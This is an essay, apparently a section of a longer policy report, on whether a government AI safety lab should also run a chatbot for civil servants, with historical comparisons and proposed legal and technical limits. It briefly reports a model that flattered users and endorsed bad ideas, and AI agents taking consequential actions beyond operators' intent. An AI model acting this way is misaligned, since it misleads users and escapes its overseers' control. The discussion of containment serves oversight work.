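A lab that only studies its model can postpone a new version when a test raises doubts. If a lab has promised a new version to twelve departments by April, postponing it will disrupt their plans, and somebody will have to explain the delay to a minister.

In the early 1970s NASA told the White House that the Shuttle would make spaceflight cheap by launching nearly all American satellites, which would take 50 flights a year. On 4 July 1982, at the end of the fourth flight, President Reagan declared that the Shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the declaration came early because NASA wanted approval for a space station, which it could not expect while the Shuttle was still in development, and because Europe's Ariane rocket had begun to compete for satellite launches.

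Neither reason concerned how well the Shuttle worked. A lab might likewise declare a pilot finished because it wants money for its next model, or because departments are about to sign a contract with a commercial supplier.

NASA never came close to its planned flight rates for the space shuttle. After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council estimated the flight rate that three orbiters (the winged vehicles that carried the crew) could sustain. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* gives that estimate and NASA's own, which assumed the lost orbiter would be replaced.

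| Plan, estimate or result | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| NASA's case for the Shuttle, early 1970s | 50 |
| NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
| Flown in 1985, the busiest year before the accident | 9 |
| National Research Council's estimate for three orbiters | 8 to 10 |
| NASA's estimated maximum with a replacement, by 1994 | 14 |
| Average flown between September 1988 and January 2003 | About 6 |

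On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The Presidential Commission found that the flight schedule had stretched the workforce to its limit. NASA's two training simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Challenger needed about 300 parts, and technicians had taken 45 of them from other orbiters. Many contract staff had worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before another attempted launch that month.

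The investigators disagreed about how much the timetable contributed to the accident. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed the managers who decided to launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. But the committee thought the fundamental problem was poor technical judgement over several years. Managers had known about the faulty joints and kept flying during a 27-month programme to correct them. The timetable probably made it harder to stop flying, but better engineers might have stopped anyway.

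After Challenger, NASA stopped calling the Shuttle operational in the way that an airliner is. Richard Truly, then head of its spaceflight programme, said of the old label, "It was a signal to the public that shouldn't have been sent." But NASA kept planning as if the Shuttle could fly on any date it chose, partly because the space station depended on it. In February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry because foam had damaged its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one of the organisational causes was treating a developmental vehicle as operational. A lab that called its service a "research preview" would therefore gain little protection from the name if it still promised departments firm delivery dates.

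A chatbot for civil servants is far less dangerous than a rocket, and a lab can withdraw a bad version within minutes. AI companies provide closer evidence. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

A public lab would have less reason to hurry because it has no investors to please, but AISI already works to AI companies' release dates. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The New York Times. Running a service would add a second set of deadlines, and the same testers might have to meet both.

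### A lab that tests its own model

AISI does not license AI systems, so it could not give its own model an official approval that it denied to others. Its findings matter because people believe its testers have nothing to gain from them. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak told The New York Times. If AISI ran a service, it too would be evaluating its own work.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known example of a dual role, in which one body judges the safety of a technology it also promotes or operates. A 1954 law required the AEC to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation.

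The conflict affected the AEC's research. In the mid-1960s, experts at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated a 1957 estimate of the damage a reactor accident could do. Reactors had grown, and the new figures were much worse. The AEC did not release the work until 1973. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor, the breeder. When small-scale tests raised doubts that emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core, the AEC held long public hearings, where experts from its own laboratories challenged its position.

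In 1973 the AEC took safety research away from Shaw's division. The next year Congress passed a law splitting the agency, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator.

The most useful lesson for an AI lab from this history concerns who controlled the research money. If the managers of a popular service also decide which experiments get chips, they can weaken safety research without suppressing any findings, simply by giving the next version of the product priority each time.

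The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, once also had a duty to promote it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said the FAA had been too lenient with the fast-growing airline. That October, Congress removed the duty to promote air travel. The legislators wrote that they did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did, but wanted to address a public perception that its two duties conflicted.

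We can't learn much from such a small change about whether ending a dual role makes people safer. American airline deaths fell over the next two decades, but better technology and a joint safety programme with the airlines are more likely explanations. The new wording also left other conflicts of interest in place. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for leaving too many safety checks to Boeing employees.

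The FAA's air traffic control service is a closer parallel to an AI lab with a chatbot, because the FAA both runs the service and oversees its safety. In 2004 it moved the controllers into a separate organisation, and soon afterward set up an office elsewhere in the agency to oversee them. At NASA, by contrast, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety engineers depended on the programme they were supposed to supervise, and that one person held at least three safety posts at once. A dual role may therefore be tolerable if the inspectors' budget and careers don't depend on the operators.

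An AI lab could also ask another country's institute to test its model. That would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the lab would still be publishing findings about its competitors. If it reported a serious flaw in a commercial assistant while departments were choosing between that assistant and the lab's own, the company would question its motives, even if the finding was correct. Ministers should also worry that a lab might find a flaw common to all language models and hesitate to publicise it, because doing so would mean switching off its own service.

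### Would companies stop sharing their models?

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, some of them very sensitive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public, for fear that people would use it to find and exploit security flaws. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI later tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its testers could therefore see abilities that ordinary customers could not use.

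A company might hesitate to give a competitor that kind of access. The risk of copying would be a better reason than lost sales, because the £90 million of licences in the earlier example is a small sum for the largest AI companies. A lab can improve its model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. A company could start to worry about this as soon as AISI trained a capable research model, before anyone outside the lab had used it. Deployment would add to the worry, since dissatisfied users would give the lab a reason to catch up.

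AISI and the companies do not seem to have published the detailed terms on which they share unreleased models, so outsiders cannot check how those terms deal with confidentiality, copying or competing products. The terms may forbid using the models to develop competing ones, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have placed that restriction on customers in their ordinary commercial terms.

A dispute between those two companies suggests that competition need not end safety testing. WIRED reported that in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models for breaking this rule but said OpenAI could still use them for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The same month, the companies published results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. But these models were already available to the public, and a company may be much more protective of one it hasn't released.

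No company is known to have refused to share a model with a government safety lab because the lab had a competing product, so that fear is still theoretical. AISI lost access in September for a different reason. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time that month, with a model called Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explains that the White House wanted to secure American systems first. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", and nobody mentioned competition from AISI.

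Like the June cut-off, the episode shows that politics can interrupt AISI's access even when AISI competes with nobody, and that AISI can do little about it. A company that disliked a state-built rival could restrict access without refusing it, by handing over its next model two days before release instead of two weeks and blaming the rush on its launch date.

### The case for having users

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release AI systems gradually, because laboratory tests cannot predict all the ways people will use and misuse them. Its April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT supports this. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a problem the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days.

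But user approval had helped to cause the mistake. In small trials before the release, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the doubts of some expert testers who felt its behaviour was slightly off. A lab that ran a service would learn from its users' complaints, but it would also have to resist some of their preferences.

The Presidential Commission agreed that use can uncover problems that tests miss, and thought NASA should learn from every flight, but the Shuttle's schedule made this difficult. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger's last flight on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, an inspection of that mission's boosters found erosion in a rubber seal, in the same kind of joint that would later fail and destroy Challenger. Managers already knew about similar erosion from earlier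 flights, so finding it sooner might not have changed their decision to launch. Still, a lab can't use its users' fault reports to improve the next version of its model if it releases that version before reading them.

The argument from accountability comes from advocates of public AI, who want governments to provide AI as a public good alongside commercial products. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024), Nathan Sanders, Bruce Schneier and Norman Eisen argue that a few companies should not make all the choices about how such an important technology works. A public body could build models openly, answer to elected representatives, and offer people an alternative that does not have to make a profit. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that a government can become dependent on a few contractors, and that it needs its own expertise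 and computing power.

These are good reasons for a state to consider owning a model, but they don't show that its safety lab should run the service. Voters can hold a minister to account for a digital agency's chatbot just as easily. A secret model that only officials use would also do little for public accountability, since voters couldn't try it or examine how it works. Accountability to politicians could also interrupt a safety lab's work. If the model gave an embarrassing answer about immigration or taxes, the minister might want it changed that day, and the researchers would have to stop their other work to change it.

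The argument about talent appears in *A New National Purpose* (2023), in which Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a British national laboratory called Sentinel. They published it five months before AISI opened. They thought that most expertise in advanced AI was inside private companies, and that Britain's public institutions had failed to foresee the importance of large language models. Sentinel would test advanced systems, develop ways to control them, and design new models that were easier to understand. It would recruit leading scientists from around the world and know enough to talk to companies such as OpenAI on equal terms.

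Blair and Hague wanted a large lab. They pointed out that Google DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, and thought it would be better to fund nothing than a lab too small to matter. AISI's planned £60 million a year is 6% of DeepMind's figure, yet it has recruited well without a frontier model or a service. Its highest salary below senior leadership is £145,000, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times. Early access to the best models and the chance to affect government policy seem to attract them. A large research model might attract more people like them, but supporting users probably wouldn't.

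Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to stay close to the frontier to assess it, and not to push capabilities further without improvements in safety. They did not plan for it to serve users, so their proposal supports the first stage of use, in which researchers study a model, much better than the later ones.

They also wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international AI regulator. It would then have both designed models and advised on the rules for them, much like the AEC. They would reply that nobody yet understands AI well enough to regulate it from a distance, so regulators need to do research themselves. This is a serious objection to strictly separating regulators from builders, because people who have never trained a large model may miss problems that its builders would recognise at once. But the builders also have more reason to excuse those problems.

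### Trials and separate operators

A limited trial could give a lab much of what it would learn from a standing service. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. Researchers who run 1,000 test conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If 500 officials each have five conversations with the model every working day for twelve weeks, they will produce 150,000 conversations and about 15 examples of the fault. The researchers can then close the accounts and study what went wrong.

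The trial would be much less useful for finding a fault that appears once in a million conversations, because it would have only a 14% chance of producing one example. A service with 500,000 equally active users would produce two or three a day, but somebody would have to notice them among 2.5 million conversations. Automated tests can also run that many conversations, although they may not reproduce the odd requests real people make.

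The kind of use matters as much as the amount. Officials who use the model to summarise case files will find invented facts, poor judgement and leaks of confidential information. They are unlikely to find out whether it would help somebody build a weapon, because they won't ask it to, whereas AISI's testers routinely do. A safety lab might learn more from a trial in which officials give the model long tasks and access to other software than from a much larger chatbot service.

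A separate operator would be better than a trial for people who want a lasting public alternative to commercial AI. Switzerland's Apertus already has one. When Swiss universities released the model in 2025, the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility put it online worldwide, so the universities did not have to run that service themselves. A separate operator could answer complaints and commit to service hours while the lab's researchers continued their research. The lab would also have less to lose by reporting a fault in the model, though its researchers might still feel protective of something they had built.

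The arrangement has drawbacks for the lab. An operator may be slow to pass on embarrassing faults, and privacy rules may prevent researchers from reading conversations that contain citizens' personal details. If the lab promises to supply new versions, it will still have release dates to meet. AI companies may be just as reluctant to share their models with a lab that trains a competing model, even if someone else runs it.

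Some effects would take too long to appear in a trial. Officials might check the model's answers carefully for the first twelve weeks and hardly at all after a year, and that decline in checking could matter more than any single fault. But a lab could study this without running its own service, because thousands of civil servants already use Microsoft's Copilot and researchers could follow them for as long as they liked.

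## Which rules could keep a safety lab from becoming a service provider?

Somebody has to enforce a trial's closing date, or the handover to another operator, after users have come to like the service. A promise from the lab's managers won't be enough, because managers leave and ministers can overrule them. Five measures could do more: a purpose clause in a statute, conditions in spending law, an end date with a review, a named operator to take over any service, and technical limits on the model. AISI has almost none of these, while a group of American research centres has worked under similar rules for decades.

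### What limits AISI now

No Act of Parliament creates AISI or lists its tasks. It is part of a government department, so it has no legal powers or limits of its own. British ministers can do most things a private person can do, including running a chatbot, without asking Parliament for a new power, as long as no law forbids it and Parliament has approved the money.

Before AISI changed its name in 2025, the government promised to put it on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with AI developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A minister in the Lords gave much the same answer in October,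 when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A year later the government still hadn't introduced its promised law on the most powerful models, according to Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs that treats AISI as one of the government's non-legislative approaches.

In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. But all ten gaps concern AI developers and the state's power over them, not what AISI may do with a model of its own.

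One of the ten could still affect a state lab. The committee thinks Britain has too few controls on how developers train and contain models and use them internally before release. If Parliament passed such controls for every developer above a certain size, the law would probably leave AISI out unless it mentioned the Crown, even if AISI trained a large enough model. British Acts don't bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless they say so or clearly imply it.

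The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the business department, but AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July. The MPs who have studied AI safety most closely are therefore not responsible for examining AISI's spending.

### The American centres

In the United States, federally funded research and development centres do long-term research that the government cannot get as effectively elsewhere. A university, non-profit body or company runs each one under contract. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are examples. Government employees run AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, so neither is such a centre, but contractor-run centres pose a similar problem. Under the purchasing rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, they get more access than ordinary contractors to sensitive and proprietary data, including suppliers' data, and in return must be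 independent and free of conflicts of interest.

Each centre needs a written sponsoring agreement with the agency that funds it. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires the agreement to state the centre's purpose and mission. The agreement or the agency's policies must also specify whether the centre may work for anyone else and, if so, for whom and by what procedure. There must be a plan for closing the centre in an orderly way, and ownership of its assets must be clear enough to divide them when it closes. For an AI lab, the assets would include chips, the model's files and any records of users' conversations.

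The government says it does not intend a centre to use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private firms, but it prohibits only one form of competition outright. When a federal agency publishes a request for proposals, a centre may not bid against companies unless the contract is to run a research centre. This ban does not apply if a department asks a centre for fifty accounts without holding a competition.

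An exception also allows a centre to work for other agencies when the work is not otherwise available from the private sector. This condition would normally rule out a general chatbot, because many companies sell one, but it might allow a model for secret files. The exception would become much easier to invoke if a foreign supplier withdrew its product. A British copy of the American rule would therefore restrain a lab least in the kind of emergency that would make its model attractive.

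An agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the agency must comprehensively review its continued use of the centre and the need for it, according to SamSearch's summary of the rule, *FAR 35.017-4—Reviewing FFRDC’s*. If the agency no longer needs the centre, another agency may take over as sponsor, according to SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-5—Terminating an FFRDC*. A rewrite of the purchasing rules, *FAR Part 35* (2025), renumbers these provisions but keeps separate sections for agreements, reviews and termination.

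In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how agencies applied such rules at eight centres. The agencies reviewed work before assigning it and held comprehensive reviews before renewal, but two of the departments had conflict-of-interest policies too vague to ensure that contractors dealt with their employees' private interests. In 2013 the GAO examined work that the Energy Department's laboratories, nearly all of them centres of this kind, did for outside customers. This work was worth roughly $2 billion a year, and the GAO found that the department did not ensure its staff consistently met the requirements for approving and monitoring it.

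These audits covered procedures, so they can't show how often a centre strayed from its mission. They suggest that agencies are fairly good at holding scheduled reviews but less good at checking each small job in between, which is discouraging because mission creep consists of small jobs.

### A purpose clause

A purpose clause in a statute lists what a body is for, and a court can stop the body from acting outside those purposes. Ministers cannot change the clause without going back to Parliament, unless the Act lets them. Congress used a statute for a similar reason when it split the Atomic Energy Commission to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its development.

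The wording of a lab's legal remit matters a great deal, because a broad remit can leave room for services. The Act that set up ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, lets it exploit scientific knowledge as well as produce it, and a chatbot could easily count as exploitation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrower remit for AISI, which would become an independent technical body outside its department with three tasks: advancing the science of evaluating and monitoring frontier AI, promoting international standards for safety tools, and supporting outside assessments of AI systems and their developers. The institute aimed to keep AISI from becoming a regulator, but its list also leaves out supplying software.

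Even so, an ambitious official could argue that watching ten thousand civil servants use a model advances the science of monitoring. A clause meant to stop deployment should therefore say what is forbidden as well as what is allowed:

*The lab may train AI models in order to study their risks. It may not supply a model, or a model's answers, to anyone outside the lab for use in their ordinary work.*

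This clause would still need an exception for real experiments, so that the lab could run a twelve-week trial it might learn from. The exception would require a published research plan, a maximum number of participants and a closing date. But it would also be the obvious way round the clause, since a department can always describe its pilot as a study.

Enforcement is the other weakness of a purpose clause, because somebody has to take the lab to court. The most likely challenger is an AI company that has lost a contract, and no company would bother to sue over a service with fifty accounts. The clause is therefore a better defence against a large service than against the first steps toward one.

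### Conditions on the money

Legislatures can also control a lab by limiting the work its money can pay for. In the United States, Congress's annual defence spending acts have capped the technical work that the Pentagon may buy from the American defence research centres. The act for 2015 set the cap at 5,750 staff-years. Staff-years are a good unit because they are harder to disguise than money, and support work would use them up quickly. But the 2015 cap did not apply to work funded by the intelligence budgets, and a similar exemption could leave work on a model for secret files uncapped.

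An existing British convention could help. Under the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, a department needs a specific law, as well as the annual spending Act, to run a new continuing service, unless the service is cheap or lasts no more than two years. A pilot could therefore go ahead without new legislation, but a continuing service might need it. This distinction is close to the one between the third and fourth stages of use. AISI can probably rely on the Science and Technology Act 1965 for its research, but the Act lets ministers pay only for scientific research, which doesn't include running a help desk.

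Officials could answer that a chatbot for civil servants is an ordinary office cost, like rent or word processors, and needs no special law. That argument is quite good for internal use but much weaker for a service to the public.

A cap on how much the lab may spend on a service would do little to prevent one. If one chip can serve 440 accounts, as in the earlier licence calculation, 20,000 accounts need 46 chips. At £2 an hour for each chip, two weeks of service would cost about £31,000, which a lab with a £60 million budget could spend without anyone noticing. Another department could also offer to pay. A useful condition would forbid the lab to spend anything on supplying AI to outsiders, whoever provides the money, and require it to report the staff time involved. Parliament would have to renew the condition every year, because a clause in an annual Act lapses with the Act.

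### An end date that means something

A service with an end date stops unless somebody decides to continue it, so nobody has to make the unpopular decision that closing a service usually requires.

The American centres have lasted for decades despite the five-year limit. Los Alamos dates from 1943 and Lincoln Laboratory, a defence centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from 1951. Many may have deserved renewal, so their age doesn't prove that the reviews failed. But the sponsoring agency that reviews a centre also depends on it, and would have to get the work done some other way if it refused renewal.

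The American review's test of "use and need" would also be a problem here, because a safety lab with 20,000 users would pass it more easily than a lab with none. The review would therefore reward the drift it was supposed to catch. It would be better to give the lab and its model separate end dates. Reviewers of the lab could ask whether its research had been worth the money. Reviewers of the model would ask what researchers still hoped to learn from it, and would ignore how many people enjoyed using it. Somebody other than the lab's sponsor should appoint the reviewers.

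A lab could avoid a retirement deadline by releasing new versions. If the charter says that a model retires after three years, and the lab releases a successor every two, no version ever reaches its end date. The three-year limit should start when the lab opens the first outside account, and updating the model should not restart it.

### A named operator

ARPA needed four years to find somebody to run the ARPANET. A lab can avoid that delay by choosing an operator before it has any users. Its charter would name a body that must take over if ministers want a service, and specify who pays. The lab could then more easily defend refusing to run the service itself, because it could refer ministers to that body.

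Britain has several candidates besides i.AI. The July reorganisation created a OneGov Delivery Agency to manage operational services at arm's length, including pensions, recruitment and security vetting, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The agency will know how to run a help desk but may not know how to run a language model. The Government Digital Service, which builds public services online, has more of the technical skill.

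The reorganisation described in the same fact sheet shows how such a clause can fail. It moved the Government Digital Service to the culture department and broke up DSIT, its former parent. If a charter written in 2025 had named DSIT as the operator, that department would no longer have existed a year later. The charter should give the duty to a ministerial post, with a requirement to name a replacement within a month of any reorganisation.

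Only a rehearsal can convincingly show that an operator is ready to run the model. Once a year, the lab could send the operator a copy to run for a day on invented documents. This would take some engineers away from research, perhaps for a week, but maintaining a permanent fallback would take much more of their time. If the operator failed two years running, Parliament would know that it could not rely on the clause.

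### Limits built into the computers

Technical limits can prevent a breach, whereas legal rules depend on people noticing one. The simplest technical limit is to run the model on machines with no connection to other departments' networks, so that nobody outside the research team has access. A civil servant then can't get access by persuading a friend at the lab to create an account. The limit fails if the lab sends the model's files elsewhere or counts more and more seconded officials as team members.

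To keep a permitted trial small, the lab should cap both serving compute, meaning the chips that answer outsiders' requests, and the number of accounts. A cap on chips alone would not reliably limit the number of users. Eight chips would serve about 3,500 accounts under the licence calculation's assumptions, but nearly 100,000 under the French inspectors' figures for light use. The same chips could also serve more users whenever engineers made the model more efficient to run. The account limit should include accounts held by software, because a single program can pass on requests from a whole ministry.

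On the model's retirement date, the lab would switch off every copy that serves outsiders but keep an archived copy, since researchers may want to compare it with later models. The lab can do this only if it knows where all the copies are.

Engineers who can set a limit can usually remove it, perhaps under pressure from someone senior. Requiring approval from a second person, who works outside the lab and reports to someone else, would prevent quiet changes and leave a dated record. The lab also has to protect these limits from the model. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, and that AISI itself had reported one of the incidents. If the model must not contact outside systems, the lab therefore has to cut the connection rather than rely on a written instruction.

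### A minister asks for the model in two weeks

Suppose a British lab has all five instruments. An Act contains the purpose clause set out above, and the annual spending Act bars the lab from spending anything on supplying AI to outsiders. A charter issued by the minister contains the other three. It requires the model to be retired in March 2029 after an independent review, and it names a government digital agency as the operator. It also bars the lab's machines from having any outside connection, allows no more than 16 chips to serve users in approved trials, and requires an official outside the lab to approve any change to these limits.

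A foreign government could order its companies to cut off British customers, and the minister could then ask the lab for 20,000 accounts within two weeks.

The technical limits cause the first delay. Sixteen chips would serve only about 7,000 accounts, so the lab would have to find another 30 chips. Engineers would also need several days to build a secure connection and check that documents from one department can't leak to another. The minister can waive the cap by amending the charter, and can tell the outside official to approve the change or replace the official with someone who will. All of this could be done within a week.

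The end date has no effect because March 2029 is too far away. The named operator could need a few extra days if it has to borrow chips, or save time if it has rehearsed. A minister who thought the agency was too slow could amend the charter and tell the lab to run the service.

The lab's director then has to point out that this would be illegal. The minister wrote the charter but can't amend an Act, so under either the purpose clause or the spending condition, the decision has to be made openly.

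| Clause | Effect during the two weeks | Can the minister waive it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in an Act | Forces an open decision | No |
| Condition in the spending Act | Forces an open decision | No |
| End date with review | None | Yes |
| Named operator | Delay of a few days, or none after a rehearsal | Yes |
| Technical limits | Delay of up to a week | Yes, though the change leaves a record |

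Parliament can change the law quickly in a crisis, so an Act is less of an obstacle then. In April 2025 it met on a Saturday and passed a law that same day letting ministers take control of a steelworks. The government in this example could probably get its law by the second weekend. The danger is that MPs legislating in a hurry would delete the purpose clause when they only needed to suspend it for a month. The lab would then come out of the emergency with less protection than before.

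The minister also has a quicker route if the Act allows the lab to hand the model to the digital agency. The lab sends the agency the model's files, the agency pays the £31,000 for chips, and the lab never becomes a supplier. Sending the files could itself count as supplying a model, so the drafters would have to decide in advance whether to allow the hand-off. They should allow it, on condition that the minister publishes the order.

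Even if the charter had contained all five clauses, the minister could have waived them all that Monday afternoon. AISI is in an even weaker position because it has no charter to amend and ministers set its tasks by announcement.

### Should there be an emergency exit?

Critics of such limits would say that they waste a public asset when the public most needs it. Taxpayers have already paid for the model. Without an assistant, each of the 20,000 officials might lose five minutes a day, about what the French volunteers saved on one summary. If an hour of their time costs £30, the delay would cost £50,000 a day, or £500,000 over ten working days, far more than the chips. The losses could be much worse if the tools had been helping to defend hospitals from cyber attacks and a working model had to stay idle until Parliament could meet.

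This is a good argument against an absolute ban, but its strength depends on how long the emergency lasts. In June the government first responded to the American order by saying it was "in touch with the US Government" and monitoring the situation, according to the Westminster Brief transcript. British users got their access back after three weeks, so a state model that took two weeks to deploy would have been useful for one week.

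The better reply is to write the emergency procedure into the Act beforehand. The minister would have to state in writing that an important supplier had withdrawn and that no adequate commercial or open model was available. The statement would go to Parliament within two days. The named operator, not the lab, would open the accounts, which would close after 30 days unless the Commons voted for one extension. Afterwards the lab would publish how many hours its engineers had spent and which experiments it had postponed. Nobody would lose time arguing about whether the law allowed the emergency access, and there would be a record of who approved it and when.

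British officials already use a similar procedure for spending. If a department's most senior official thinks that a minister's plan is irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value for money, the official can ask for a written direction before carrying it out. The minister may give one within hours. The official then sends the papers to the public auditor, and the department normally publishes them. Ministers gave a direction for the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which lent money to small firms during the pandemic, and the scheme opened as planned in May 2020. A direction makes clear who took the decision, but it doesn't make illegal spending legal.

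Emergency powers tend to last, though. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Renewal is easy when the person who declared the emergency, or a successor in the same post, can extend it alone. The extension should therefore require a vote, and only one extension should be allowed. A government that wanted the service for longer would have to pass an ordinary law and find a permanent operator.

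A minister may have good reason to keep secret that the government has lost access to a tool its security services rely on. In that case, the minister could give the statement to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, and publish it later. The committee would provide weaker scrutiny than the whole House, but its members could still ask on the thirtieth day whether the accounts had closed.
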